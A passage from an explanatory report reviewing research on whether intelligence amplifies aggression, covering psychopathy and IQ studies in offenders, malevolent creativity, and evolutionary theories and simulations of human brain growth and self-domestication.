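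The correlation cannot refute the amplifier view, because intelligence could reduce aggression on average while increasing it in some people. A study that doesn't measure hostile drive can only estimate the average effect. In the earlier invented population, that average was −0.35, although intelligence made the most hostile tenth more aggressive. A second population with a b of −0.35 and a c of 0 would have the same average, but intelligence would make everyone in it less aggressive by the same amount. To tell the two apart, researchers have to measure hostility or related traits, such as psychopathy, along with intelligence, and check whether the effect of intelligence changes as those traits increase.

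## Does intelligence make hostile people more dangerous?

The amplifier view predicts that intelligence will increase aggression most, or reduce it least, among the most hostile people. The most direct psychological test of this prediction is to measure hostility and intelligence in the same people. Few researchers have run this test, and most of them used psychopathy as their measure of hostility.

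### Psychopathy and the dark triad

Psychopathy is a cluster of lasting personality traits that includes callousness, lack of remorse, grandiosity, impulsivity and a tendency to lie and manipulate. *Facets of Psychopathy, Intelligence, and Aggressive Antisocial Behaviors in Young Violent Offenders* (González Moraga, Garcia and colleagues, 2019) puts its prevalence at about 1 per cent of the general population and 15 to 25 per cent of prisoners. Assessors usually measure it with the Psychopathy Checklist. They interview a person, read his files and rate 20 traits from 0 to 2, for a maximum score of 40. Most of the traits fall into four facets: interpersonal (charm, lying and manipulation), affective (lack of guilt and empathy), lifestyle (impulsivity and irresponsibility) and antisocial (early behaviour problems and a varied criminal record).

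Psychologists call psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism the dark triad. Narcissists overestimate their own importance, and Machiavellian people exploit others in a calculating way. The three often occur together, but a narcissist may only want admiration and never hurt anyone.

Psychopathy is an imperfect measure of hostile drive in the narrow sense of a wish to hurt or dominate. A man without empathy or remorse may have no such wish, but he has little reason to hold back when hurting someone would benefit him. If greater intelligence made him more violent, researchers couldn't tell from his psychopathy score whether he enjoyed cruelty, which would fit the amplifier view, or only wanted money, which would fit the weak generator view.

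The checklist also counts past crimes, so part of any link between psychopathy scores and crime comes from the criminal records included in the scores. González Moraga and colleagues cite studies in which the antisocial facet accounted for most of the checklist's ability to predict reoffending.

### Are psychopaths cleverer than other people?

According to *Psychopathy, intelligence and emotional responding in a non-forensic sample*, studies have mostly found weak links between intelligence and scores on the psychopathy checklist. This differs from films, where psychopaths are often geniuses, like Hannibal Lecter in *The Silence of the Lambs*. It also differs from the earlier view of the psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley, who set out the first formal criteria for psychopathy in 1941 and described the psychopath as "usually more clever than the average person".

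Sanchez de Ribera, Kavish and Boutwell (2018), in *Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, personality disorders, & conduct problems*, pooled 105 correlations from studies of intelligence and antisocial traits, with 27,094 participants. The correlation between intelligence and psychopathy was −0.07, which means the two share about half of 1 per cent of their variance. An earlier meta-analysis of the dark triad by O'Boyle and colleagues (2013) found no link between psychopathy and intelligence, but Sanchez de Ribera and colleagues think that result may have been biased because the analysis left out prisoners, psychiatric patients and children.

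These figures count against the strong generator view. If intelligence made people ruthless, psychopaths should be more intelligent than average, but they seem to be very slightly less intelligent. The figures don't count against the amplifier view, because two traits can strengthen each other's effects without being correlated. Even if tall people are no more likely than short people to love basketball, a tall person who loves it will still be a better player than a tall person who doesn't.

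### Young offenders in the United States

The largest study to find the pattern the amplifier view predicts followed 1,354 young people in Philadelphia and Phoenix who had committed serious offences. Palo Alto University's *IQ Moderates the Relation between Psychopathy and Juvenile Offending* summarises the study, by Hampton, Drabick and Steinberg (2014). Assessors rated the young people's psychopathy and tested their IQ. The young people then reported which kinds of aggressive and money-making offences they had committed. More psychopathic youths reported more offending whatever their IQ, but the difference was larger among those with higher IQs. Offending was highest among those relatively high in both.

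The result was less consistent at follow-up. Three years after the first interview, IQ strengthened the link between psychopathy and money-making crime but not the link with aggression. After seven years, IQ strengthened the link with aggression but not the link with money-making crime, and the effect on aggression appeared only for the part of psychopathy that covers social deviance. If intelligence reliably made psychopathic people more dangerous, the effect should not switch from one kind of crime to another.

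The follow-up results also came from a score that counts how many kinds of offence a boy has committed. A boy who gets into a fight every week scores one, while a boy who has hit someone once and threatened someone once scores two. Intelligent psychopathic youths could therefore score higher because they commit more kinds of offence, even if they don't attack more often or do more harm.

*Verbal Ability and Delinquency* (Muñoz, Frick and colleagues, 2008) found a sharper contrast among 100 boys in a detention centre. The researchers measured callous-unemotional traits, the part of psychopathy involving a lack of guilt, empathy and feeling, and gave the boys a vocabulary test that correlates strongly with IQ. Boys with better verbal ability reported less violence if they were low on callous traits, but more if they were high on them. The boys who were high on both reported the most violence.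 Narcissism showed no such pattern.

The boys also played a computer game against a fictitious opponent who taunted them after some of their losses, and the researchers measured how much the boys sweated in response. The callous boys with better verbal ability reacted least. This makes it less likely that a quick temper explains their violence, and fits better with cold-blooded aggression. But a taunt from a stranger in a game may not produce the anger that leads to real fights, and with only 100 boys split into four groups, a few unusual boys could have skewed the result.

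Muñoz and colleagues cite two similar findings. Johansson and Kerr (2005) found that among psychopathic prisoners, those with the highest IQs had the most severe criminal histories, while among other prisoners, those with high IQs had the fewest problems. Lahey and colleagues (1995) followed children with behaviour problems for four years. In most of the children, higher intelligence made the problems more likely to fade, but in those who had a parent with antisocial personality disorder, a diagnosis based on a long history of breaking rules and violating others' rights, it made the problems more likely to persist. These children may have inherited hostile traits that intelligence strengthened, or the more intelligent ones may have learned more from their parent's bad example.

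The largest test of callous traits gave much weaker support. Myers (2016), in *Examination of the Successful Psychopathy Conceptualization in Youth with Callous-Unemotional Traits*, studied 1,216 boys after their first arrest, for offences such as theft, vandalism and minor assault. She asked about their aggression every six months for two years. Callous boys reported more physical aggression than the other boys, and the difference was larger among those with higher IQs.

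This result could easily be due to chance. Myers tested whether intelligence, impulse control or executive function changed the effect of callous traits on eleven outcomes, including crime, wages and after-school activities. That makes 33 tests, and at the usual 5 per cent threshold, one or two should come out positive by chance. Two did, one for physical aggression and one for a total aggression score that includes it. Both disappeared when Myers stopped adjusting for the time boys had spent locked up.

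None of these studies provides much evidence about very intelligent people. The average IQ in Myers's sample was 88, so a boy who scored higher than five out of six others in the study was only about average for the general population. Muñoz's boys scored lower still, and many in the "high verbal ability" half would have been below average outside the detention centre. If these studies do show amplification, it is between low and average intelligence.

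### Evidence that points the other way

González Moraga and colleagues tried to repeat Hampton's finding with 269 men aged 18 to 25 who were in Swedish prisons for violent crimes. They tested each facet of psychopathy separately and found that its relationship with aggression depended on intelligence for only one, the interpersonal facet. Among men of average intelligence, those who were more charming and manipulative had more aggressive histories, while among men with IQs below 90, they had less aggressive ones. The whole model, including IQ and the interpersonal facet, explained just under 3 per cent of the differences in aggression between the men.

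Even this small effect is doubtful. Most of the men scored zero on the interpersonal facet, so the result depended heavily on the few who didn't. With four facets tested, there was also nearly a one in five chance that at least one would seem to matter by luck. For the affective facet, which covers callousness and so is closest to what Muñoz and Myers measured, the interaction was almost exactly zero.

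The study was also a poor test of planned violence. Its measure of aggression covers tantrums, fights, trouble at school and self-harm, and González Moraga and colleagues acknowledge that it mostly captures reactive aggression. According to *From Stable Traits to Dynamic Mechanisms*, a review of research on prisoners, interpersonal traits are more closely tied to proactive violence. If intelligence helps manipulative men plan robberies, the study would not have detected it.

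In *Examination of Intelligence as a Compensatory Factor in Non-Criminal Psychopathy*, Wall, Sellbom and Goodwin (2013) gave 372 American undergraduates a short intelligence test and questionnaires about psychopathic traits and crime. Students with more psychopathic traits reported committing more crimes, but the link was weaker among the more intelligent students. This supports the idea that intelligent psychopaths can get what they want without breaking the law, for instance by cheating in exams or flattering the boss.

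The effect was clearest for a trait called fearless dominance, which combines social confidence, a taste for risk and calm under stress. This trait does not involve a wish to hurt anyone, and some psychologists consider it a form of healthy extraversion that should not be part of the definition of psychopathy. Coldheartedness, which is closer to callousness, did not interact with intelligence. In one of the twelve analyses, non-verbal intelligence strengthened the link between selfish impulsivity and crime.

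Most of the crimes were also non-violent. The most common were driving while drunk or high, which about a third of the students admitted, and drug offences, which about a quarter admitted. Three quarters of the sample were women, and Wall and colleagues point out that women's aggression more often takes forms such as gossip and ostracism, which the questionnaire did not cover. The study is therefore weaker evidence that clever, cruel students avoid violence than that clever, fearless ones avoid drink-driving.

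*Assessment of Psychopathy Among Justice-Involved Adult Males With Low Versus Average Intelligence* (Kim, Xu and Neumann, 2024) found nearly the reverse of Hampton's result. It compared men in the justice system who had IQs below 85 with those who had higher IQs. The psychopathic men with low IQs had the most violent offences. If that pattern is real, low intelligence and psychopathy strengthen each other's effect on violence, and c is negative.

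The best evidence against the idea that intelligence simply amplifies aggression comes from a meta-analysis of longitudinal studies by Ttofi, Farrington and colleagues (2016), which Sanchez de Ribera and colleagues cite. Among people already at high risk of offending, the odds of staying out of crime were 2.32 times as high for the more intelligent as for the less intelligent. Among low-risk people, the odds were 1.33 times as high for the more intelligent, which could be due to chance.

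Suppose that half of high-risk people with lower intelligence stay out of crime, so their odds of doing so are 1 to 1. If the odds are 2.32 times as high for the more intelligent, about 70 per cent of them would stay out. If 90 per cent of low-risk people with lower intelligence stay out, and the odds are 1.33 times as high for the more intelligent, the figure would rise to about 92 per cent. The low-risk gain is smaller partly because that group has little room for improvement, but also because its odds rise by a smaller factor. If the odds in the high-risk group had also risen by a factor of 1.33, only 57 per cent of the more intelligent would have stayed out.

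This finding isn't strong evidence that c is negative, because people can be at high risk of offending for reasons other than hostility, such as growing up poor or having friends who steal. A clever boy in a rough neighbourhood who never wanted to hurt anyone may avoid crime by doing well at school. The finding is therefore evidence against the idea that intelligence makes every risk of crime worse, but it doesn't show how intelligence affects cruelty. Offending also includes theft and drug dealing, which don't always involve aggression.

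### What a sample of offenders leaves out

Studies have found the amplifying effect mostly among people the authorities had already caught, and the protective effect among students and in research that followed people over time. Myers makes the same observation about young people, and notes that her sample could not have included callous boys who never broke the law. Leaving them out can create a false interaction.

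A hypothetical example has four groups of 100 men, divided by IQ (lower or higher) and by whether they are hostile. Among the non-hostile men with lower IQs, 30 commit two violent acts each. Among the hostile men with lower IQs, 30 commit two each and another 30 commit ten each. The rest commit none. In the higher-IQ groups, half as many men fall into each violent category. Higher intelligence therefore halves the total number of violent acts in this example, among both hostile and non-hostile men.

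Now suppose the courts convict every violent man, except that men with higher IQs who commit only two acts escape conviction two times out of three. A researcher who studies only convicted men would find the averages in the last two columns of the table.

| Average number of violent acts | All men, lower IQ | All men, higher IQ | Convicted men, lower IQ | Convicted men, higher IQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
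| Not hostile | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 | 2 |
| Hostile | 3.6 | 1.8 | 6 | 8 |

Among the convicted men, intelligence appears to make hostile men more violent and to make no difference to the others. The amplifier view predicts exactly this pattern, but intelligence actually reduced violence in both groups. The pattern arises because the researcher never sees the intelligent hostile men who committed no violence and sees only a third of those who committed a little, so most of the intelligent hostile men in the sample are the worst offenders.

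Selection can also hide amplification. If the most violent of the more intelligent hostile men escaped conviction, the convicted group would contain only those with two acts each, compared with an average of six for the less intelligent hostile men. Intelligence would then appear to reduce violence, even if each man who escaped had committed fifty acts.

Kim's and Hampton's results may differ because a count of known offences leaves out those that clever offenders conceal, while an interview may uncover them. Myers compared the two kinds of measure directly. She expected callous traits to be less strongly linked to arrests among the more intelligent boys, because they would be better at avoiding the police. The link was, if anything, slightly stronger among them, so she found no sign that clever callous boys were escaping arrest.

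Student samples have the opposite problem. They leave out the most dangerous people, whatever their intelligence, because someone violent enough to go to prison at 17 is unlikely to be in a psychology class at 18. To avoid both problems, researchers would need to measure hostility and IQ in a whole generation of children before any had offended, and then follow them. The Swedish military records cover a population that large and include IQ scores, but they contain no comparable test of psychopathy.

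An offender's ability to stay free also affects how much harm he does. Myers cites research in which psychopathic serial killers who had avoided arrest for long periods had greater cognitive abilities than other violent offenders. A killer who kills one person a year has two victims if he is caught after two years and ten if he is caught after ten. If intelligence helps killers avoid arrest, it would amplify total harm without making them attack more often. But such killers are extremely rare, and researchers can only study the ones who eventually got caught.

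Intelligence may also change the form of aggression. Wall and colleagues cite a study of adolescents with serious behaviour problems in which those with higher verbal IQs committed less impulsive physical aggression but more premeditated theft. We would expect this if intelligence restrains impulsive aggression and helps with planned offences. Myers looked for a similar pattern in relational aggression, which means hurting people by damaging their friendships or reputation. Callous traits had a slightly larger effect on relational aggression among boys with higher IQs, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

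### Inventing ways to cause harm

Other researchers have studied malevolent creativity, which means inventing original ways to harm someone on purpose. This step comes before any attack. Creative ability overlaps with intelligence but isn't the same thing, so these studies test the amplifier view less directly than IQ studies do. However, they let researchers measure ability, hostile traits and anger separately in people who have never committed a crime.

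*Generating, evaluating, endorsing, and implementing malevolent creativity* (Perchtold-Stefan, Rietzschel and Baas, 2025) describes four ways of measuring malevolent creativity. Some researchers ask people to list unusual uses for an everyday object and count the harmful ones. Others describe an awkward social situation and see whether anyone suggests something harmful without being asked. A third method is a questionnaire about how often people have such ideas. In the fourth, participants imagine that someone has cheated them and have a limited time to think of original ways to take revenge. Raters then count the ideas that are both harmful and at least moderately original.

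People who come up with more ideas in general also tend to come up with more harmful ones, and brain activity looks similar during both tasks. People who score high on hostile traits such as the dark triad or sadism report many more malevolent ideas in questionnaires, but the link shrinks or vanishes when other people rate how original their ideas are. A cruel person may therefore want to do harm more often without being better at inventing new ways to do it.

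The strongest experimental evidence is for anger and provocation, because researchers can assign them at random. In one experiment, people who had been made to feel excluded from a group then thought of more original ways to hurt people who had played no part in the exclusion. In another, people who faced large losses in a prisoner's dilemma used more malevolent tactics in a later negotiation. Provocation also seems to bring out existing hostility. People with aggressive tendencies produced more malevolent ideas than others when a problem was hostile, but not when it called for helping someone.

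Perchtold-Stefan and colleagues tentatively conclude that creative ability, antisocial personality and negative emotion each contribute separately to the number of harmful ideas people produce. Separate contributions alone would not establish the amplifier view, which also predicts that ability adds more harmful ideas in hostile people than in kind ones.

Linnell and Reiter-Palmon (2026), in *Cognitive underpinnings of malevolent creativity*, tested whether thinking harder about a problem leads people towards harm or away from it. They gave 155 working adults a story about a data scientist whose manager treats him less fairly than his colleagues. Participants first restated the problem in as many ways as they could and then suggested solutions, without being asked for revenge. Restating the problem might have given them time to calm down and find a constructive answer, or it might have led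 them to consider questions such as how to get even.

People who restated the problem in more ways suggested more original solutions, and also more harmful ones. People one standard deviation above average in restatements were about 0.3 standard deviations above average in harmful ideas. So harmful ideas did not come mainly from people who had barely thought about the problem, as we would expect if malevolent creativity were just an impulsive reaction.

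But Linnell and Reiter-Palmon only measured how many restatements people produced and didn't assign some people to produce more, so a third factor, such as effort or writing talent, could explain both results. People with many ideas will also have more harmful ones, even if they are no more inclined to harm. If one idea in twenty is harmful, someone with twenty ideas will have one harmful idea on average, and someone with forty will have two. The researchers tested another 150 people with a story about an overworked nurse, but excluded that story from the main analysis because raters could not agree which solutions were harmful. A walkout, for example, might force a hospital to improve conditions or put its patients at risk.

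People can also think of ways to do harm without wanting to do it, as a novelist does when plotting a murder. Perchtold-Stefan and colleagues note that revenge fantasies are common while actual revenge is much rarer, and that scores on malevolent creativity tests correlate only 0.14 to 0.36 with people's own reports of malevolent behaviour. In one study, police officers who worked in a maximum-security prison thought of more malevolent ideas than the prisoners did, though the officers presumably had less wish to do harm. They may have thought of more because they had seen so many examples.

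Creative people and aggressive people may act on ideas for revenge under different conditions. In a preliminary study by Perchtold-Stefan and colleagues, 160 people invented ways to take revenge and then rated how likely they would be to carry them out in various circumstances. Those who scored higher on the creativity test said they would be more likely to act if they would face no bad consequences or felt a need to restore justice. More aggressive people were more likely to say they would act when they were very angry, when their pride was hurt, or in front of witnesses. The correlations were only about 0.2, and people may be wrong about what they would do. Still, someone who would take revenge only when it was safe is easier to deter than someone who would do it in a rage in front of witnesses, but is more dangerous when nobody can punish him.

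## Did fighting shape the evolution of human intelligence?

The studies of hostile people examine how intelligence affects aggression, but over evolutionary time aggression may have affected intelligence. If our ancestors had to outwit rivals to get food or mates, the winners may have passed on both their intelligence and their competitiveness. People would then be clever and quarrelsome because competition favoured both traits, even if neither caused the other.

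Suppose each unit of hostile drive adds 2 units of aggression and intelligence adds none. One species faces little competition and evolves a drive of 1 and an intelligence of 1. Another faces fierce competition and evolves a drive of 3 and an intelligence of 3. Their aggression levels are 2 and 6, so a researcher who measured only intelligence and aggression would conclude that each unit of intelligence adds 2 units of aggression.

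The human brain has tripled in size over the past four million years. It makes up about 2 per cent of the body's weight but uses about 20 per cent of its energy at rest, so most theories explain its growth by a benefit large enough to make up for the extra energy. They differ on whether that benefit came from fighting, scheming, cooperating or finding food.

### The killer ape theory

In 1953 Raymond Dart proposed that greater aggression set our ancestors apart from other apes, and that killing drove human evolution. Robert Ardrey popularized the idea in *African Genesis* (1961). On this account, walking upright freed the hands to hold weapons, and the urge to kill is still a basic part of human psychology. The opening of the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* tells much the same story.

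Dart's theory lost support in the 1970s. His evidence had always been thin, and the palaeontologists C. K. Brain and Elisabeth Vrba refuted it. Primatologists also discovered that chimpanzees kill members of their own species, so killing could not be what set humans apart. Wrangham (2019), in *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression*, puts the rate of aggressive conflict within human groups at between a hundredth and a thousandth of the rate among wild chimpanzees and bonobos. Even if Dart had been right about the weapons, they would not by themselves explain large brains, since crocodiles are effective killers with small brains.

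### Outwitting the neighbours

A later theory emphasized cunning instead of weapons. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey suggested in 1976 that the hardest problems primates face come from each other, and Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten developed the idea in 1988 as the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis. Monkeys and apes that live in groups compete for food and mates, and a clever one can win without fighting, for example by giving a false alarm call and eating the food the others leave when they run. *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?* describes the winners as better at tracking information about others and using it strategically.

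Two correlations made the hypothesis popular. Dunbar and Shultz (2017), in *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?*, report that primates with a relatively larger neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, deceive each other more often. According to Stout (2018), the anthropologist Robin Dunbar found that species with a larger neocortex live in larger groups, but that neocortex size was unrelated to how much fruit they ate or how far they ranged. Many sceptics took this as proof that social life, rather than the search for food, had enlarged primate brains.

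Later comparisons have been less favourable. Chambers, Heldstab and O'Hara (2021), in *Why big brains?*, found consistent links between primate brain size and ecology, particularly diet, and some support for a link with social life. *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions* found that the distance a primate species travels each day, a rough guide to how hard its food is to find, clearly predicted its brain size. Population density, a rough guide to the complexity of its social life, was a much weaker predictor.

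None of these correlations can show what caused what. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025), in *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, point out that brains may have grown for some other reason and then allowed animals to live in larger groups. Dunbar and Shultz argue that the hypothesis also does not explain why primates form close groups. If living closely together mainly meant being exploited, primates would do better in loose herds or alone.

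The name also suggests more nastiness than the evidence supports. The Montreal Review's *Machiavellian intelligence in primates and Machiavelli* quotes the primatologist Frans de Waal, who felt uncomfortable calling his chimpanzees Machiavellian. An adult male also needs intelligence to wait for the right moment to make peace with a rival, or to keep track of favours.

### War between groups

The biologist Richard Alexander argued that once our ancestors had become the dominant species in their surroundings, predators and hunger mattered less and competition with other humans mattered more. Mark Flinn, David Geary and Carol Ward developed this theory in 2005. In their account, alliances compete with other alliances, and any group that gets better at planning or working together forces its neighbours to improve too. Unlike cold winters, rival groups can learn to counter a new tactic. This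 could explain why human brains kept growing after people were already clever enough to feed themselves.

Chimpanzees are a problem for any theory that relies on war between groups to explain human intelligence. According to Wrangham, they die in such conflicts at rates of the same order of magnitude as nomadic hunter-gatherers, yet their brains are about a third the size of ours. Alexander's theory could explain this difference, because chimpanzees never came to dominate their surroundings as humans did.

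Another version of the theory holds that war made people more peaceful within their own groups, because groups whose members got along would beat groups whose members quarrelled. Wrangham doubts this. Among chimpanzees, violent males dominate their own communities and also take part in the most lethal group conflicts known in any non-human primate. Studies across human cultures find that societies with more war also have more violence between individuals.

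### A simulated arms race

Gavrilets and Vose (2006), in *The dynamics of Machiavellian intelligence*, built a computer simulation to find out whether competition could drive up intelligence and how long that might take. They simulated groups of 50 to 150 individuals in which males compete for mates using learned strategies, such as ways to deceive a rival or win an ally. The simulation works like this:

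1. Each individual inherits two traits, learning ability and cerebral capacity. The first affects how quickly it picks up strategies, and the second limits how many it can hold. Both start at zero.
2. Raising either trait makes an individual less likely to survive, because a large brain uses energy and makes birth more dangerous.
3. Individuals occasionally invent strategies, and others may learn them. The more useful strategies tend to be more complicated and so harder to learn.
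4. Males compete in pairs. The male whose strategies have the higher total usefulness is more likely to win. One who knows three strategies worth 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 has a total of 1, so he would usually beat a male who knows a single strategy worth 0.6.
5. Males who win more contests father more offspring, who inherit their parents' traits with occasional mutations.

In the simulation, almost nothing changes for thousands of generations. A male with only the ability to learn, or only the capacity to store what is learned, has the disadvantages of a larger brain but no benefit. Eventually a few individuals inherit both traits and learn something useful from others. Further increases in either trait then help males win, and intelligence rises rapidly in what Gavrilets and Vose call a cognitive explosion. It ends when the disadvantages of a larger brain prevent further gains or capacity reaches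 its set limit.

The whole process takes about 10,000 to 20,000 generations. At 23 years per generation, that is 230,000 to 460,000 years, which is fast in evolutionary terms. The reward for winning also affects how far intelligence rises. When Gavrilets and Vose cut the number of females that an unbeaten male could fertilise from 20 to 5, average cerebral capacity fell by about a sixth, from 57 to 47.5.

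Males end up knowing more strategies during the explosion, but the average complexity of those strategies falls because simple ones spread faster than difficult ones.

Gavrilets and Vose wanted to test whether the hypothesis was plausible, and they say that their model cannot prove what happened or explain why the explosion occurred only in our lineage. The model also does not depend on violence. *Runaway brain-culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains* uses it to illustrate that almost any skill, including toolmaking as well as deceit, could drive brain growth if it was hard to learn, passed from one individual to another and led to more offspring.

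The simulation also has no trait for how willing a male is to fight, so intelligence changes who wins contests without making males want more of them. Competition can therefore lead to the evolution of intelligence even if intelligence never causes aggression. Gavrilets and Vose add that a brain that evolved to outwit rivals can also be used for tasks such as coping with a harsh climate or inventing new technology.

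### An arms race over trust

Cooperation can also start an arms race. *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence* (McNally, Brown and Jackson, 2012) simulated populations of 50 small neural networks, programs loosely modelled on brain cells, which played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against each other. Two players who cooperated got 6 points each, and two who defected got 2 each. If only one defected, the defector got 7 and the other player got 1. Networks with higher average scores left more offspring, but each additional cell reduced a network's chances of reproducing. A network with no additional cells could only always cooperate or always defect, while a larger one could react to its partner and remember earlier rounds.

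A larger brain is a net advantage only when there are different kinds of partner to tell apart. We can see this by comparing three networks in a game long enough that the first round hardly matters: one that always cooperates, one that always defects, and one that cooperates only with partners who cooperate in return.

| Possible partners | Always cooperates | Always defects | Cooperates conditionally |
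|---|---|---|---|
| All defect | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Half defect, half cooperate conditionally | 3.5 | 2 | 4 |
| All cooperate conditionally | 6 | 2 | 6 |

In the first and last rows, a simpler network scores as well as the conditional one and avoids the penalty for extra cells. The conditional network has the best score only in the middle row. McNally and colleagues found something similar in the prisoner's dilemma, where selection for intelligence over 50,000 generations was strongest while cooperation was increasing.

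Cooperation then tended to decline once it became common. Networks that always cooperated could spread because their simpler brains carried a smaller fitness penalty. They were easy to exploit, so defectors spread next, along with clever cheats that cooperated at first and then defected. McNally and Jackson (2013) focused on this link between cooperation and deceit in a follow-up paper, *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception*.

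Populations of more intelligent networks cooperated less on average in the prisoner's dilemma, with a correlation of −0.23. They cooperated very slightly more in the snowdrift game, in which two drivers are stuck and each would rather dig alone than stay stuck. In both games, greater intelligence led to wider swings between high and low cooperation. At Warwick, by contrast, the higher scorers cooperated much more when they were likely to meet again. The difference may arise partly because McNally and colleagues measured intelligence by counting a network's cells, which indicates how complicated its behaviour could be but not how good its choices are.

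Both simulations produce an arms race, but they have different implications for human nature. If our ancestors became intelligent by competing for mates, we might expect evolution to have favoured a strong desire to beat rivals. If they became intelligent by working out whom to trust, we might expect it to have favoured loyalty to good partners and suspicion of cheats. We can't tell from either simulation which happened, because the results are in arbitrary units that we can't compare with a real brain.

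### Rivals or the search for food?

*Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution* (González-Forero and Gardner, 2018) presents a model that predicts brain and body size in kilograms. Each simulated female divides her energy between her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body. A larger brain lets her learn more skills, which she uses to get more energy. She faces four kinds of challenge, and González-Forero and Gardner searched for the mixture of challenges that best reproduced the adult brain and body sizes of each human species.

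| Challenge | Example | Best fit for modern humans | Best fit for Neanderthals |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person against nature | Finding food alone | 60% | 80% |
| Partners against nature | Finding food together | 30% | 20% |
| One person against another | Outsmarting someone to get food | 0% | 0% |
| Partners against other partners | Two people outsmarting another two | 10% | 0% |

The figures of 30 per cent for cooperation and 10 per cent for war describe how often people faced each challenge, not how much of human brain growth each caused. In this reconstruction, only the struggle with nature made brains larger. Cooperation made them smaller, because someone with a skilled partner can get by with a brain that uses less energy. Competition between groups generally did too, since it also involves relying on a partner.

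Competition between individuals led to arms races in the model, but these failed to settle on a brain of human size for another reason: getting food from rivals becomes harder as they become cleverer. In some versions of the model, brains grew but bodies ended up too small. When such competition was more common, individuals could do better by reproducing early instead of growing a large brain.

These results count against the idea that fighting over food made people intelligent, but they don't refute Gavrilets and Vose, who simulated males competing for mates. González-Forero and Gardner modeled only females, who compete only for energy. Their model's close match to human brain and body size is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they could adjust three of the percentages to match those two numbers. The model also roughly reproduces the length of human childhood and adolescence. That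 is somewhat better evidence, although they set several other values by hand to fit human growth.

González-Forero later revised the explanation in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (2024), which concludes that in the model, large brains were a by-product of selection for fertility later in life. This fertility depends on the number of mature follicles (the structures in the ovary that release eggs). Because of how the body develops under hard living conditions, genes that led to a larger brain also tended to produce more of these follicles later on. Culture probably helped, because people who can learn from others' accumulated knowledge keep gaining useful skills for longer.

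This conclusion follows partly from the model's assumptions. Every female has the same chance of surviving at each age, and fertility depends only on her follicles, so in the model quick thinking cannot improve a woman's chance of surviving a raid. González-Forero says that researchers could change the model to let evolution favour cognitive ability directly.

The fossils only partly support the model. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles found that it matches the growth of the modern human brain fairly well but predicts that Neanderthal brains reach full size too early. For *Homo habilis*, an early human species, it predicts implausible swings in brain size between 400 grams and almost a kilogram. They also know of little data that could test the percentage the model assigns to each challenge.

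If the search for food explains most human brain growth, gaining rank mattered less to the evolution of intelligence than Zador and LeCun suggested. But that would support their wider view that intelligence need not bring a desire to dominate, because intelligence could have evolved without rivals to defeat. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles mention AI only to note that larger artificial networks tend to perform better, which they give as one reason to think larger brains made our ancestors more capable.

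### Killing the bully

The theories so far concern how conflict affected intelligence. Wrangham proposes that intelligence, in the form of language and planning, later changed how aggressive people were. His starting point is that humans resemble domesticated animals. Foxes and mink bred only for tameness also tend to change in appearance. Compared with their wild ancestors, domesticated mammals tend to have smaller bodies, shorter faces, smaller teeth and less difference between the sexes. Fossils of *Homo sapiens* show similar changes, starting with skulls from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco that are about 315,000 years old. Wrangham infers that selection against reactive aggression had already begun by then, a process he calls self-domestication.

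Any such theory has to explain what stopped the best fighters from having the most children. In most primates that live in groups of several males and females, the top male gets his position by beating the others one at a time, and he usually fathers the most young. Wrangham considers nine explanations and finds most of them weak on this point. For example, if women had begun to prefer gentler men, a violent man could still have forced himself on them. Weapons would have made it safer to kill a violent man, but earlier human species probably had weapons too and show no signs of domestication.

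He favours what he calls language-based conspiracy. Suppose a bully would win nine out of ten fights against any other man in his group. Nobody will challenge him alone, but five men who attack him in his sleep run little risk. They must first agree on the plan, though, and whoever suggests it to the wrong person may be killed. Language lets people sound each other out, compare grievances and fix a time and place. If groups kept killing their most domineering men, those with violent tempers would leave fewer children, and reactive aggression would decline over thousands of generations.

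Recent hunter-gatherers provide some support. In nomadic societies, groups of men restrain would-be tyrants and kill them if milder measures fail. Wrangham assumes that people did the same in the distant past. The killings are themselves proactive aggression, and as *Honor in the Wild* notes, the self-control that stops people from lashing out also helps them carry out planned killings.

In this account, intelligence both amplifies aggression and restrains it. The men who kill a bully already want to be free of him, and language and planning give them the means. But because bullies die before they can have more children, later generations inherit less hostile drive. The equation at the start of the report treats drive and intelligence as separate quantities and leaves out any effect that one has on the other over many generations. If Wrangham is right, intelligence helped to reduce the drive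 behind impulsive violence in our species by making these killings possible.

### Doubts about self-domestication

Wrangham acknowledges that the timing of language is speculative and that his theory is hard to test. Nobody can observe how people 300,000 years ago dealt with bullies, and the customs of recent hunter-gatherers may have arisen much later. If complex language appeared only 100,000 years ago, it could not explain faces that had started to shrink 200,000 years earlier.

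The bones could also have other explanations. Shorter faces and smaller teeth might reflect a softer diet rather than a calmer temperament. Domesticated animals tend to have smaller brains than their wild relatives, but human brains did not shrink until near the end of the last ice age, and researchers dispute whether even that decrease is meaningful. Wrangham cites studies in which men with narrower faces are less reactively aggressive, but studies of living men are only indirect evidence about extinct humans.

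Coalitions may not need language. By Wrangham's own account, female bonobos band together against aggressive males, and bonobos show signs of self-domestication. *The emergence of egalitarianism in a model of early human societies* describes an earlier simulation by Gavrilets and others in which individuals' willingness to help each other in conflicts changed with experience. Under some conditions, the group suddenly became fully equal, even though the simulation did not represent language. If simple loyalty is enough to bring down a tyrant, greater intelligence may have made such killings safer, but they may have been possible without it.

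Self-domestication would also have left people with a dangerous ability, because men who can secretly agree to kill a tyrant can also agree to kill a neighbour who owns something they want, or someone who merely breaks with custom. Wrangham's theory explains why the most hot-tempered men would have had fewer children, but patient, well-liked men who planned such murders might have had more.

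## Are more intelligent animals more violent?

In Wrangham's account, killing a bully took language and planning, but ants go to war without either. Morris-Drake, Kennedy and colleagues (2022) note in *Variation between species, populations, groups and individuals in the fitness consequences* that groups of the same species come into conflict in animals from primates to ants. Thousands of workers from one ant colony can attack a neighbouring colony without any of them needing to know that there is a war. Each worker recognises nestmates by smell, attacks ants that smell of another colony, and releases chemicals that draw more workers to the fight.

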